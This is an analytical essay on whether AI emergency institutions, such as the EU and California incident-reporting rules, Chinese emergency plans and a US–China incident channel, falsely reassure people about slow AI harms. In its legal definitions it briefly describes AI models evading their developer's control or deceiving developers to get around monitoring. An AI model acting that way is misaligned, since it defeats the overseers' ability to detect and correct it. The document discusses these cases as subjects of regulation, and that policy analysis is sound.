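# Do standing AI emergency institutions create false reassurance?

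## What AI emergency institutions do and which harms they miss

Standing AI emergency institutions are permanent arrangements that governments make for sudden events involving artificial intelligence. They include direct lines between governments, rules that require AI companies to report incidents, and organisations that coordinate the response to serious incidents. Most are very new. The European Union, China and California all issued detailed rules or guidance on AI incidents in 2025.

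Some critics think these institutions may unintentionally make citizens and officials worry less about AI risk, because a government with an AI hotline and a crisis plan appears to have the risk under control. Hotlines and crisis plans are used only when something sudden happens, but some of the harms that worry researchers most would build up over years without any sudden event. People who mistake protection against emergencies for protection against AI risk in general would be falsely reassured, meaning they would be more confident that someone is handling the risk than the actual protection warrants.

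The criticism starts from the claim that these institutions respond to events, which readers can check against the institutions' rules.

### Hotlines, notification protocols and crisis response bodies

A hotline, or incident channel, is an agreed direct line that governments use to warn or question each other during an incident. One government decides to call, officials on the other side answer, and the two governments decide what to do next. The United States announced such a channel for AI in September 2026, after a summit with China. The best-known earlier example is the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow.

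A notification protocol leaves less to discretion because it obliges a developer or a state to report a defined kind of incident, usually within a set time. The EU has a detailed one in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that people can put to many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT). Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as a way of complying with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

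A signatory that learns its model led, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident must report it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It is ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. These periods begin once the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. The report must say what the company has done about the incident and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company must update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

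A crisis response body is an organisation with the staff and authority to coordinate action once someone has recognised an emergency. China comes closest to having one for AI, because it has begun to add AI to the emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for early warning and emergency response on AI. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. These sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four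 phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

Two of those four phases come before any emergency, so the system does more than respond. But Zhang and colleagues find the preventive part underdeveloped. They read China's current rules as dealing mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities well before anything goes wrong. They compare this to preferring fire-resistant building codes over fire escapes.

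### What counts as an incident

Each of these arrangements needs someone to decide that an event is serious enough. That decision is harder when a second country is involved, because there is no agreed list of events that warrant a call. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for this decision and tests them on ten cases.

An assessor applies eight criteria in order to classify each incident as escalate (governments need to coordinate), alert (governments should share information) or discard. The first criteria establish whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion applies, such as the one for military uses. The assessor escalates the incident immediately if it involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of control by the developer, even if no one has been harmed yet. Otherwise,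 the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, and if so counts them together, then rates the harm on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible damage with effects in other countries, and near misses.

The criteria classified five of the ten cases as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They worked well on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. For example, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was escalated immediately. Two other cases were much harder to classify. In one, thousands of uncoordinated users had xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak. In the other, OpenAI estimated that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal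 thoughts. No single image or conversation came near the threshold.

Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated once the assessors grouped the small incidents together. That is encouraging, but their account is not entirely consistent. They also report that, under the scale's quantified descriptions, neither case reached level 4, the level needed for escalation, in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining categories. The escalations therefore seem to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement that these harms were plainly severe. The researchers chose and rated the ten cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

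The deeper difficulty is that the ChatGPT case has no beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of continuing, low-level harm across a large population a "standing condition." A standing condition either meets the criteria permanently, which makes the alarm useless, or never meets them, which leaves the harm out.

Standing conditions are one kind of slow harm, meaning damage that accumulates in small steps, none of which counts as an emergency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar category, a gradual loss of control in which many smaller disruptions, with no single agent or defining event behind them, weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

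### A billion dollars, all at once or over ten years

California's law shows the problem in numbers. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in one of two outcomes: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The loss must come from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

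- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other three kinds do not all require 50 victims. Stolen or altered model weights count if they result in death or bodily injury, as does loss of control of a model that causes either. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception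 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

In a hypothetical case, unsupervised agents built on one large model defraud 20,000 consumers a month of $500 each. The losses come to $120 million a year, reaching $1 billion after a little more than eight years. After ten years, the agents have taken $1.2 billion from 2.4 million people. If they had stolen that amount from a bank in one afternoon, the loss would have exceeded the $1 billion statutory threshold. But the largest single event in this case is a $500 theft, one two-millionth of the threshold.

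A lawyer could reply that the whole campaign is one incident, which has some force because the statute does not define "incident". But Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 has no provision for adding related events together, whereas EU rules require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. California could adopt that rule, and it would cover the fraud.

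The statute would not cover a loss of the same size in wages. If companies use models from several developers to do work that people used to do, and 100,000 workers each earn $3,000 a year less as a result, the loss is $300 million a year and $3 billion over ten years, three times the statutory figure. However long the losses continue, they involve no incident of a kind the statute covers, because nobody has built a weapon or committed a crime and no model has escaped anyone's control. Lost wages may not even count as a loss of "property" under the law.

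It would be unfair to fault SB 53 for this, because legislators wrote it to address the threats named in its findings: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. But those summaries rely on the same definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only harm from a single incident. From 2027, a state department will review each year whether the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to need updating, but that review won't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

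Europe's reporting threshold is much lower. Under the Code of Practice, one death or serious harm to one person's mental health is enough for a report. Companies must also include any patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect with the incident. But the report has to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation to them, which suits a cyberattack far better than a decade of falling wages. The Code is more likely to cover slow harms through the risk assessment that companies carry out before they release a model. When they list the risks to assess, companies are supposed to draw on examples that include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The Code also requires every signatory to treat four risks as systemic, of which only harmful manipulation looks much like a slow harm. The other three are weapons of mass destruction,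 loss of control and cyberattacks.

Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy that financial regulators already use for fraud, which is also ongoing. Banks track their fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal rise in the rate of some harm would trigger a report, even if no single case stood out. This would require harms that can be counted, agreed categories for them, and continuous data. Developers currently hold most of the data and publish occasional snapshots.

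### Gradual disempowerment

The harm that most concerns critics is very hard to count. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces human participation in each, without any AI system seizing power.

They start from the view that large institutions serve people reasonably well today, partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that these institutions depend on people. An economy has needed workers, and because the workers earn wages they are also the customers whose wishes it meets. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and a population that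 mostly obeys the law without coercion, which gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Ideas and customs have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a culture that ruined its own members tended to die out with them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what these institutions do when they can manage without people.

AI weakens firms' and states' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to other work. AI may come to compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. A firm that keeps humans in charge would then lose ground to one that does not, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a voice.

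Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice this decline and stop it, because each remedy depends on an institution under the same pressure. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich on AI would spend some of their wealth influencing the state and public opinion. The decline could also look like success for a long time. In the milder version of their scenario, people keep their wealth in absolute terms and GDP grows quickly, while the share of economic decisions that people make shrinks towards zero. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford necessities. Neither version requires a particular day on which someone should have called for an emergency response.

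This is an argument about incentives, illustrated with historical examples. It has no experimental support, and it depends on AI becoming a good substitute for most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms of this scenario and of another gradual one. Event triggers are weak whichever side is right, because they are also a poor fit for a present problem, the estimated half a million troubled ChatGPT users a week.

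Crisis management researchers described this pattern before anyone applied it to AI. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call it a creeping crisis, a threat to widely shared values or vital systems that develops over a long time, gives warning through smaller events, receives intermittent attention, and never gets an adequate response from the authorities. Such a crisis may continue even when people know all about it and agree that it is urgent. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, observe that almost every public body in Europe now has a crisis room and a trained communications team, and that nearly all claim to manage risk systematically too. Creeping crises fall in the gap between crisis response and risk management.

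Planning for AI crises can leave out slow harms without anyone intending it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a library of scenarios to help governments work out what powers and staff they would need. Where they could, they picked scenarios with "rather clear trigger events or tangible harms", because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where a government can step in. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it tends to exclude slow harms from the start. They did include the concentration of power, which can be gradual. They also remark that if no government capability proved indispensable for a scenario, the problem might be "not acute response at all".

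Governments can also neglect sudden AI emergencies. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues complain that Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks and leaves out acute AI emergencies.

### What the institutions are good for

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies and governments have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and very little into coordinating a response when prevention fails. In a crisis today, officials and companies would be having some of the most important conversations for the first time, with little time to settle who calls whom. Mengesha draws on older fields for examples of what works. The International Health Regulations require states to report warning signs within a fixed time, so that all states have the same information. The International Atomic Energy Agency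 provides a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so that governments don't have to argue over terms during one. These regimes share advance commitments to notify, compatible procedures, and a standing place to meet.

Mengesha also draws on climate cooperation experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avert a disaster. When players did not know exactly where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate. He infers that AI developers and governments will likewise do too little if they cannot see how the others would respond, and that publishing plans in advance would help. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on AI.

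A little evidence comes from AI planning itself. In the pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, the capabilities to bring institutions into action and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy a government might adopt. The researchers rightly treat this result as tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

Slow harms do not make emergency institutions redundant, because a society that AI had weakened over many years might still face a catastrophe on a particular day and need a working hotline. Critics can accept this, since their complaint is that once the hotline exists, people stop worrying about some harms and stop asking for other protections.

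## The false reassurance argument, premise by premise

The complaint that people stop worrying once a hotline exists combines several claims about what people notice, believe and do. A critic who concludes that the hotline does more harm than good needs all five of these:

1. An audience notices the institution.
2. The audience infers that someone is handling AI risk as a whole, beyond emergencies.
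3. That inference lowers the audience's concern or effort.
4. Slow harms lose attention that they would otherwise have had.
5. The loss exceeds what the institution adds.

Each claim builds on the one before, so doubt about any of them weakens the conclusion. As a hypothetical example, someone who gives each claim a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are should give the whole argument only about a 17% chance. A more modest critic, who accepts the hotline and only wants governments to do more about slow harms as well, doesn't have to show that the hotline does more harm than good.

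### What would refute each claim

Surveys could settle whether people know these institutions exist. If hardly anyone has heard of an AI hotline, it can't have reassured the public, though it may have reassured officials.

The inference mistakes a part for the whole, an error that pandemic planning can illustrate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. Anyone who thought the influenza plans protected against pandemics in general was wrong. Official language about AI makes a similar mistake easy. The White House statement on the US–China incident channel, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also announced a new dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's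 name for AI. A hurried reader could confuse the channel with the dialogue and conclude that the governments had taken on AI's risks in general. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to notify each other of incidents, but not to discuss comprehensive governance of AI.

Researchers could test the inference by asking people whether anyone is dealing with a problem such as falling wages caused by AI. The inference fails if people who know about the institution are no more likely to say yes than people who don't. To show that the reassurance is false, researchers would also have to work out how well existing law protects wages.

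Suppose a survey finds that people who think the government has AI under control worry less. The belief may have calmed them, or calm people may be more likely to trust the government. An experiment could test this by randomly choosing who reads about the institution. If the readers stay as worried and as active as everyone else, the claim that the institution reduces concern and effort is wrong. Researchers would need to measure worry and effort separately. The sociologist Yashwant Singh, in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It's Missing Everything That Came After*, writes that awareness of AI's dangers "can become a substitute for action", a way of appearing serious that uses up the energy for change. If he is right, people could do less about a harm without worrying any less, which a survey of worry alone would not detect.

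Lost attention is harder to study, because the claim compares what happens with what would have happened without the institution. Researchers could count laws, staff, research money and news stories about a harm such as job loss. If these grew just as fast where an emergency body existed as where none did, that would refute the claim. Some practitioners assume that attention is scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) starts from limited resources and public attention, and ranks risks by their potential consequences and urgency. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. A harm that leaves thirty years to intervene will tend to look less urgent on this scheme, however large it becomes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption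 of scarcity in assessing the related argument that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms.

Whether the loss exceeds the gain is partly a question of values. Even with perfect measurements, somebody would have to decide how much delay in protecting wages is worth accepting for a smaller chance of a catastrophic accident. But if an AI hotline stopped an accident from turning into a war, while support for action on slow harms fell by only a fraction of a point, few critics would still say the loss was larger.

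### The public, officials and developers

The public, government officials and AI developers see different amounts of these institutions, so the argument can hold for one audience but not another.

Most people will probably never hear of a reporting deadline or a technical hotline. Those who do will know little about what it covers and could easily misunderstand it. But there is little sign so far that the public is reassured. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk), cites figures showing that 89% of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator with real powers and only 15% think there is currently enough regulation. Britain has had a government institute for AI safety since 2023, and it doesn't seem to have persuaded people that the state has AI under control. This is weak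 evidence, because the institute's main job is to test models, not to respond to emergencies, and the figures do not compare people who know about it with people who don't.

Officials notice emergency institutions because they set them up and pay for them. The officials who drafted a hotline's terms also know what it leaves out. A finance minister or a member of parliament may know only that the government has an AI emergency body, and seems more likely to misjudge what that body can do. Officials can also be too confident without any such body. *The current bottleneck is political will*, another post on the forum, describes an unspoken belief among decision-makers that "surely the people building it know how to make it safe". The companies have never claimed to have solved the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. This is one observer's impression, but if it is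 accurate, these officials are trusting the companies, and abolishing a hotline would not change their minds.

Developers know the institutions well, since their own staff have to file the incident reports. They are unlikely to believe that a hotline takes care of falling wages. Their effort could still drop if they treat meeting their reporting duties as all they are responsible for. But incentives are a simpler explanation for developers doing little about slow harms. In *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, also on the forum, one analyst scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on a scale from 0 (no mention of a risk) to 3 (rules with enforcement). Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's scored 2.3 and 0.0. The analyst thinks companies leave out the risks in which they are part of the problem, such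 as job losses and market concentration. A company with that incentive would neglect those risks whether or not anyone felt reassured.

### Warranted reassurance, inattention and distraction

Sometimes people are right to worry less. The US and Chinese armed forces have a direct line, and during a war scare in 2020 Mark Milley, then America's most senior general, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts the episode in arguing for an AI hotline. If Milley meant what he said, the Chinese general had good reason to relax. A citizen also has good reason to relax if she thinks an AI hotline makes it less likely that two governments will mistake an accident for an attack. Her reassurance is false only if she extends it to harms the hotline does nothing about.

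Someone who has never thought about AI's effect on wages is inattentive, not falsely reassured. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking people whether anybody is dealing with the problem. The inattentive person doesn't know, while the falsely reassured person says yes and may name the institution. News coverage may be enough to correct inattention, but a falsely reassured person needs to learn that the institution doesn't do what they think it does.

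Governments can neglect slow harms without holding any false belief about them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which repeated crises pull analysts and money away from prevention, and its account does not require anyone to think that the slow problems are solved. Governments can also narrow their attention deliberately. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mandate from broad safety towards national security. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), this removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. That could have happened even if all the officials involved had deeply shared those concerns.

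Deliberate distraction requires a motive. For example, a government might publicise a hotline to avoid a debate about job losses. False reassurance can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. Distraction can also succeed without reassuring anybody, if it frightens people about something else. An internal memo could prove that a minister meant to distract the public, but proving that people felt reassured requires evidence about what they believe.

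### A secret hotline, two countries and a smoke alarm

If two governments set up an AI hotline and told only a small circle, the argument would imply no effect on public opinion, because the public wouldn't know about the line. If public concern about slow harms fell anyway, something else must have caused the fall. The few officials who knew about the line could still relax, perhaps wrongly. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Chinese or Russian armed forces might be able to fake their way through a crisis call, "perhaps giving the Pentagon a false sense of security". That danger can arise without a public announcement, but it concerns the emergencies that military hotlines exist for, so it is no reason to think that insiders would also relax about slow harms. A critic who cares only about public opinion should have no objection to the secret hotline, although secrecy has its own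 drawbacks in a democracy.

The argument requires a comparison between two countries that are alike in every way, except that one has an AI crisis response body. If people in that country were less willing to support action on slow harms, the body would have to be the cause. No real pair of countries comes close to this. China listed AI security incidents in its 2025 emergency plan, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) traces the underlying system back to the early 2000s, and Chinese politics and media differ from other countries' in many ways that affect what people ask of their government. Countries that worry more about AI are probably also more likely to set up a response body, so a simple comparison could find more concern in the countries that had one, even if every such body lowered concern.

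The comparison also depends on how much attention slow harms already receive. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* gave economic and systemic risks the lowest average score of eight categories, 0.30 out of 3, and found almost no coverage of crisis coordination. Emergency institutions therefore contributed little to governments' neglect of slow harms at the time. They could still slow later growth in attention, but researchers would have to follow the two countries for years to see it.

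A final example is a family that installs a smoke alarm in a house whose foundations are sinking. The alarm works, and hardly any homeowner would think it also detects subsidence. If the family ignores the cracks, the more likely reasons are that the cracks grow slowly and repairs are expensive. This counts against the argument unless people are more likely to make this mistake about AI. They probably are, because people know that fire and subsidence are separate problems, but they use the phrase "AI risk" for both a stolen model and falling wages. A citizen also has no easy way to check whether her influence over the economy is shrinking, while a homeowner can see the cracks.

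The smoke alarm is still worth having in a sinking house, because the house can also catch fire. If the family has become complacent, the remedy is to keep the alarm and call a surveyor.

### Why the average can mislead

A new emergency institution may also make some people more worried, because they take it as a sign of danger. In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 people notice a new AI crisis response body. Of these, 120 think the government has the problem in hand, and their support for action on slow harms falls by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The other 180 conclude that AI must be dangerous, and their support rises by 5 points, which offsets three-quarters of the total fall.

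| Group | People | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not notice | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Feel reassured | 120 | −10 | −1,200 |
| See a sign of danger | 180 | +5 | +900 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | −0.3 on average | −300 |

If a share *r* of those who notice feel reassured, average support among them changes by 5(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 5 − 15*r*, points. That is zero when *r* is one third, or 100 of the 300 people. In the example *r* is 40%, so average support falls slightly. If only 60 people felt reassured, average support across all 1,000 would rise by 0.6 points. The number of people who notice affects the size of the change but not whether it is positive or negative. If all 1,000 people noticed and 40% of them felt reassured, the average would fall by one point instead of 0.3.

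The one-third figure depends on the assumption that a reassured person moves twice as far as an alarmed one. If both moved equally far, the effect would be zero when half of those who noticed felt reassured. Nobody can tell without data whether the true effect is positive or negative.

An effect of this size would be very hard to detect. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is also an invented figure, a study comparing two groups would need about 109,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment in which everyone in one group read about the response body could look for the one-point effect instead, with about 9,800 people in each group, but it would not measure how many people would notice the body in ordinary life. A poll that shows no change in the average is therefore poor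 evidence that nothing happened, since in this example 300 people changed their minds and most of the movement cancelled out.

Average opinion can also be a poor guide to the effect on lawmaking, because some people have far more influence over laws than others. Suppose a parliamentary committee is about to approve, by five votes to four, a bill that requires companies to report job losses caused by AI. One member of the majority hears about the new response body, decides that it will deal with the problem, and changes sides. The bill fails, although national opinion has hardly moved. Hearing about the body could also alarm a member of the minority into saving a different bill, so the example doesn't show that the overall effect among officials is negative. But a few officials could matter more than thousands of voters, and researchers would have to look for them in interviews and committee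 records.

### Who has made the argument

A limited search of policy commentary from 2025 and 2026 found no source that makes all five of the argument's claims about an AI emergency institution. Several writers make some of them, usually about another form of AI governance.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* comes closest. The analyst argues that company safety policies create "a false sense of coverage" because they are strong on the technical risks that currently attract the most public attention, and so seem more complete than they are. This is the same inference from part to whole, applied to company policies instead of hotlines. The scores, though one person's judgements, are good evidence that the policies leave things out, but they are no evidence that anyone believes the policies cover more than they do.

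Other papers make the same kind of claim about officials. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), which examines attempts to govern AI through the written instructions developers give their models, describes a "false sense of control" among policymakers who believe they have dealt with a risk when basic questions remain open. Its evidence is that people cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its instructions. That concerns how well the protection works and doesn't show how confident policymakers are. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) uses a similar phrase, "the illusion of control", for regulation that treats AI as a simple matter of cause and effect. It also predicts that people will lose trust in institutions as the gap between appearance and reality widens. If so, false reassurance would wear off, though perhaps only after the damage had become hard to reverse.

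Singh agrees with the critics that crisis institutions are bad at spotting slow harms. But his main complaint is that AI has too few institutions, and he wants permanent ones that prevent harm.

Parts of the argument predate AI hotlines. Tech Policy Press' *The siren song of AI safety*, on the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, warns that calls for "safety" could narrow the debate, as research on American prisons suggests they have done before. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* observed that most governments had so far chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had set up safety institutes instead. This pattern is consistent with officials letting a visible body substitute for regulation, but equally consistent with governments never having wanted regulation.

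*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written by some of the researchers who worry most about sudden disaster, asks how to follow an AI emergency with robust solutions "rather than shallow, local patches". The concern is that governments will relax after dealing with an emergency, whereas critics of standing institutions think people may relax before one happens.

Visible action can also fail to reassure people who pay close attention. When Donald Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with the heads of six AI companies in September 2026, commentators mocked it. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who read the accord as the companies telling the public to trust them. Marcus follows AI for a living, so his reaction is weak evidence of how most people saw the announcement.

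Supporters of emergency institutions rarely answer the argument directly, but much of their case bears on how large the benefits are. A humanitarian emergency worker writes in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* that it is still unsettled who would declare an international AI emergency and who would speak to the public during one. A response body could settle both questions. Godek and Elmgren observe in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the U.S. and Chinese governments have managed to keep talking about shared risks when meetings are regular and "the scope stays narrow". A hotline that also dealt with wages and the concentration of power might not survive, so leaving out those issues, as critics object to, may be necessary to have a hotline at all.

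In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international rules that governments now refuse to accept, provided that institutions and draft agreements are ready beforehand. Their examples include the nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. If they are right, an emergency body could eventually protect people against much more than emergencies. But in both examples the new rules dealt with the kind of failure that had just occurred, so a slow harm that never causes a disaster may never prompt new rules.

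## Symbolic policy and the US–China AI incident channel

Political scientists have long described "symbolic policies", which calm people without protecting them. These policies mainly create an impression and change little about what anyone does. Critics of emergency institutions can use the idea to explain how false reassurance could arise and to decide what evidence to look for. The most prominent AI case to test it on is the incident channel that the United States and China announced on 25 September 2026.

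### Edelman on why protest subsides

The political scientist Murray Edelman set out the theory in a 1960 article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, and built his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* around it. The US Congress had passed laws against monopolies and overcharging after loud public campaigns, but scholars who later studied how agencies applied such laws often found that the regulated businesses did well and the public got much less than promised. Edelman wanted to explain why few members of the public complained.

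Edelman's explanation depends on the difference between organised and unorganised groups. An organised group, such as an industry association, wants something tangible, for example a licence or a tax exemption. It employs people who read the detailed rules, and it keeps pressing after each success. An unorganised group, such as consumers, is large and anxious about a threat that its members only partly understand. They rarely follow how an agency enforces a law, so they mainly learn that the law exists. That relieves their anxiety, and they stop pressing. The organised group then faces less opposition when it bargains over the details.

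One of his examples was the federal income tax. Its rates rose steeply with income, which made it look as if wealthy people paid their share, but exemptions that few voters had heard of reduced what the rich owed. Edelman also claimed that the most publicised provisions of a law tend to have the least effect on who gets what. Officials can even make a law ineffective through quiet decisions and small budgets, provided they don't repeal it.

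He thought people are receptive to symbols when a large group's economic security is threatened and no organisation defends that group's interests. Office workers who fear that AI will lower their wages are roughly in this position, since few belong to a body that bargains over AI on their behalf.

Edelman's evidence was thinner than his influence suggests. He relied on other scholars' studies of regulatory agencies and on psychological research about how anxious people handle information. He did not measure what the public believed before and after a law passed, so he could not show that reassurance caused the silence. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), published a year after Edelman's book, offered a rival explanation. Olson argued that large groups usually fail to organise because each member gains little from their own effort. Someone who would save $20 a year on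 electricity has no reason to spend a month lobbying, however worried they are. If Olson is right, the public should be quiet both before and after a symbolic law passes, whereas Edelman's explanation implies that it goes quiet only afterwards. Any test therefore needs to compare public activity before and after the law.

### Structures for show and plans for the unmanageable

Edelman wrote about the audience. Two later works explain why institutions might produce empty measures without anyone setting out to deceive.

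The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt departments, plans and procedures because everyone expects a respectable organisation to have them. The procedures bring legitimacy, and with it money and political support, whether or not they help with the work. Since following them strictly could disrupt the work, organisations let the official structure and daily practice drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They maintain it by avoiding close inspection. A hospital, for example, is more comfortable counting the patients it has treated than the patients it has cured. The article is theoretical, drawing on examples from schools, hospitals and firms without testing the theory systematically. It raises the possibility that a government could set up an AI crisis unit mainly because other governments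 have one, even if the unit's staff sincerely believe in it.

Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage, which Clarke, a sociologist, called "fantasy documents". Planners made an unfamiliar catastrophe look manageable by likening it to something familiar. Cold War officials drew on experience of smaller disasters when they planned for survival after a nuclear war, and oil companies reasoned from small spills to very large ones. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the industry's plan promised equipment at a spill within about five hours, but it took more than twelve.

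Clarke chose case studies in which the plans were implausible, so his book shows that fantasy documents exist, but not how common they are among emergency plans. One of his cases also counts against the idea that such plans reliably calm people. The owners of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island wrote an evacuation plan for the surrounding area, which gave opponents something specific to attack. Suffolk County and New York State refused to take part, residents kept protesting, and the finished plant never went into commercial operation.

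### Five checks

These accounts suggest five things to look for in a new emergency institution:

- A written trigger, meaning an agreed rule about which events call for action. A vague rule leaves the details to whoever keeps pressing, and without a rule nobody can show that an official should have acted and didn't.
- A named owner, meaning a particular office that must answer the call. Decoupling is easier when responsibility belongs to two governments in general.
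- A duty on developers to report. Governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of, and this is also the point at which an organised interest would have to bear a cost.
- Money and staff. Edelman's empty laws often lacked them, and the oil industry's plan assumed equipment that was not ready.
- A record of use, including drills and routine exchanges. Use exposes a plan to the kind of inspection that Meyer and Rowan thought organisations avoid.

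The checks measure an institution's substance, not whether it reassures anyone. A well-funded institution can still mislead people about what it covers, and an empty one may not reassure anyone. The checks also can't detect arrangements that governments keep secret. The EU's reporting rules do well on the written trigger because they define incidents and set deadlines, so it is reasonable to expect the same of an AI institution.

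### What the two governments announced

The White House announced the channel in a fact sheet late on the last day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has one sentence on a new dialogue about the risks and benefits of "SI" (super intelligence), one on the timing of the next exchange, and one on the agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is equally short and refers to "AI-related incidents". American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement.

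Both governments said more publicly about what to call the technology than about when to use the hotline. The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

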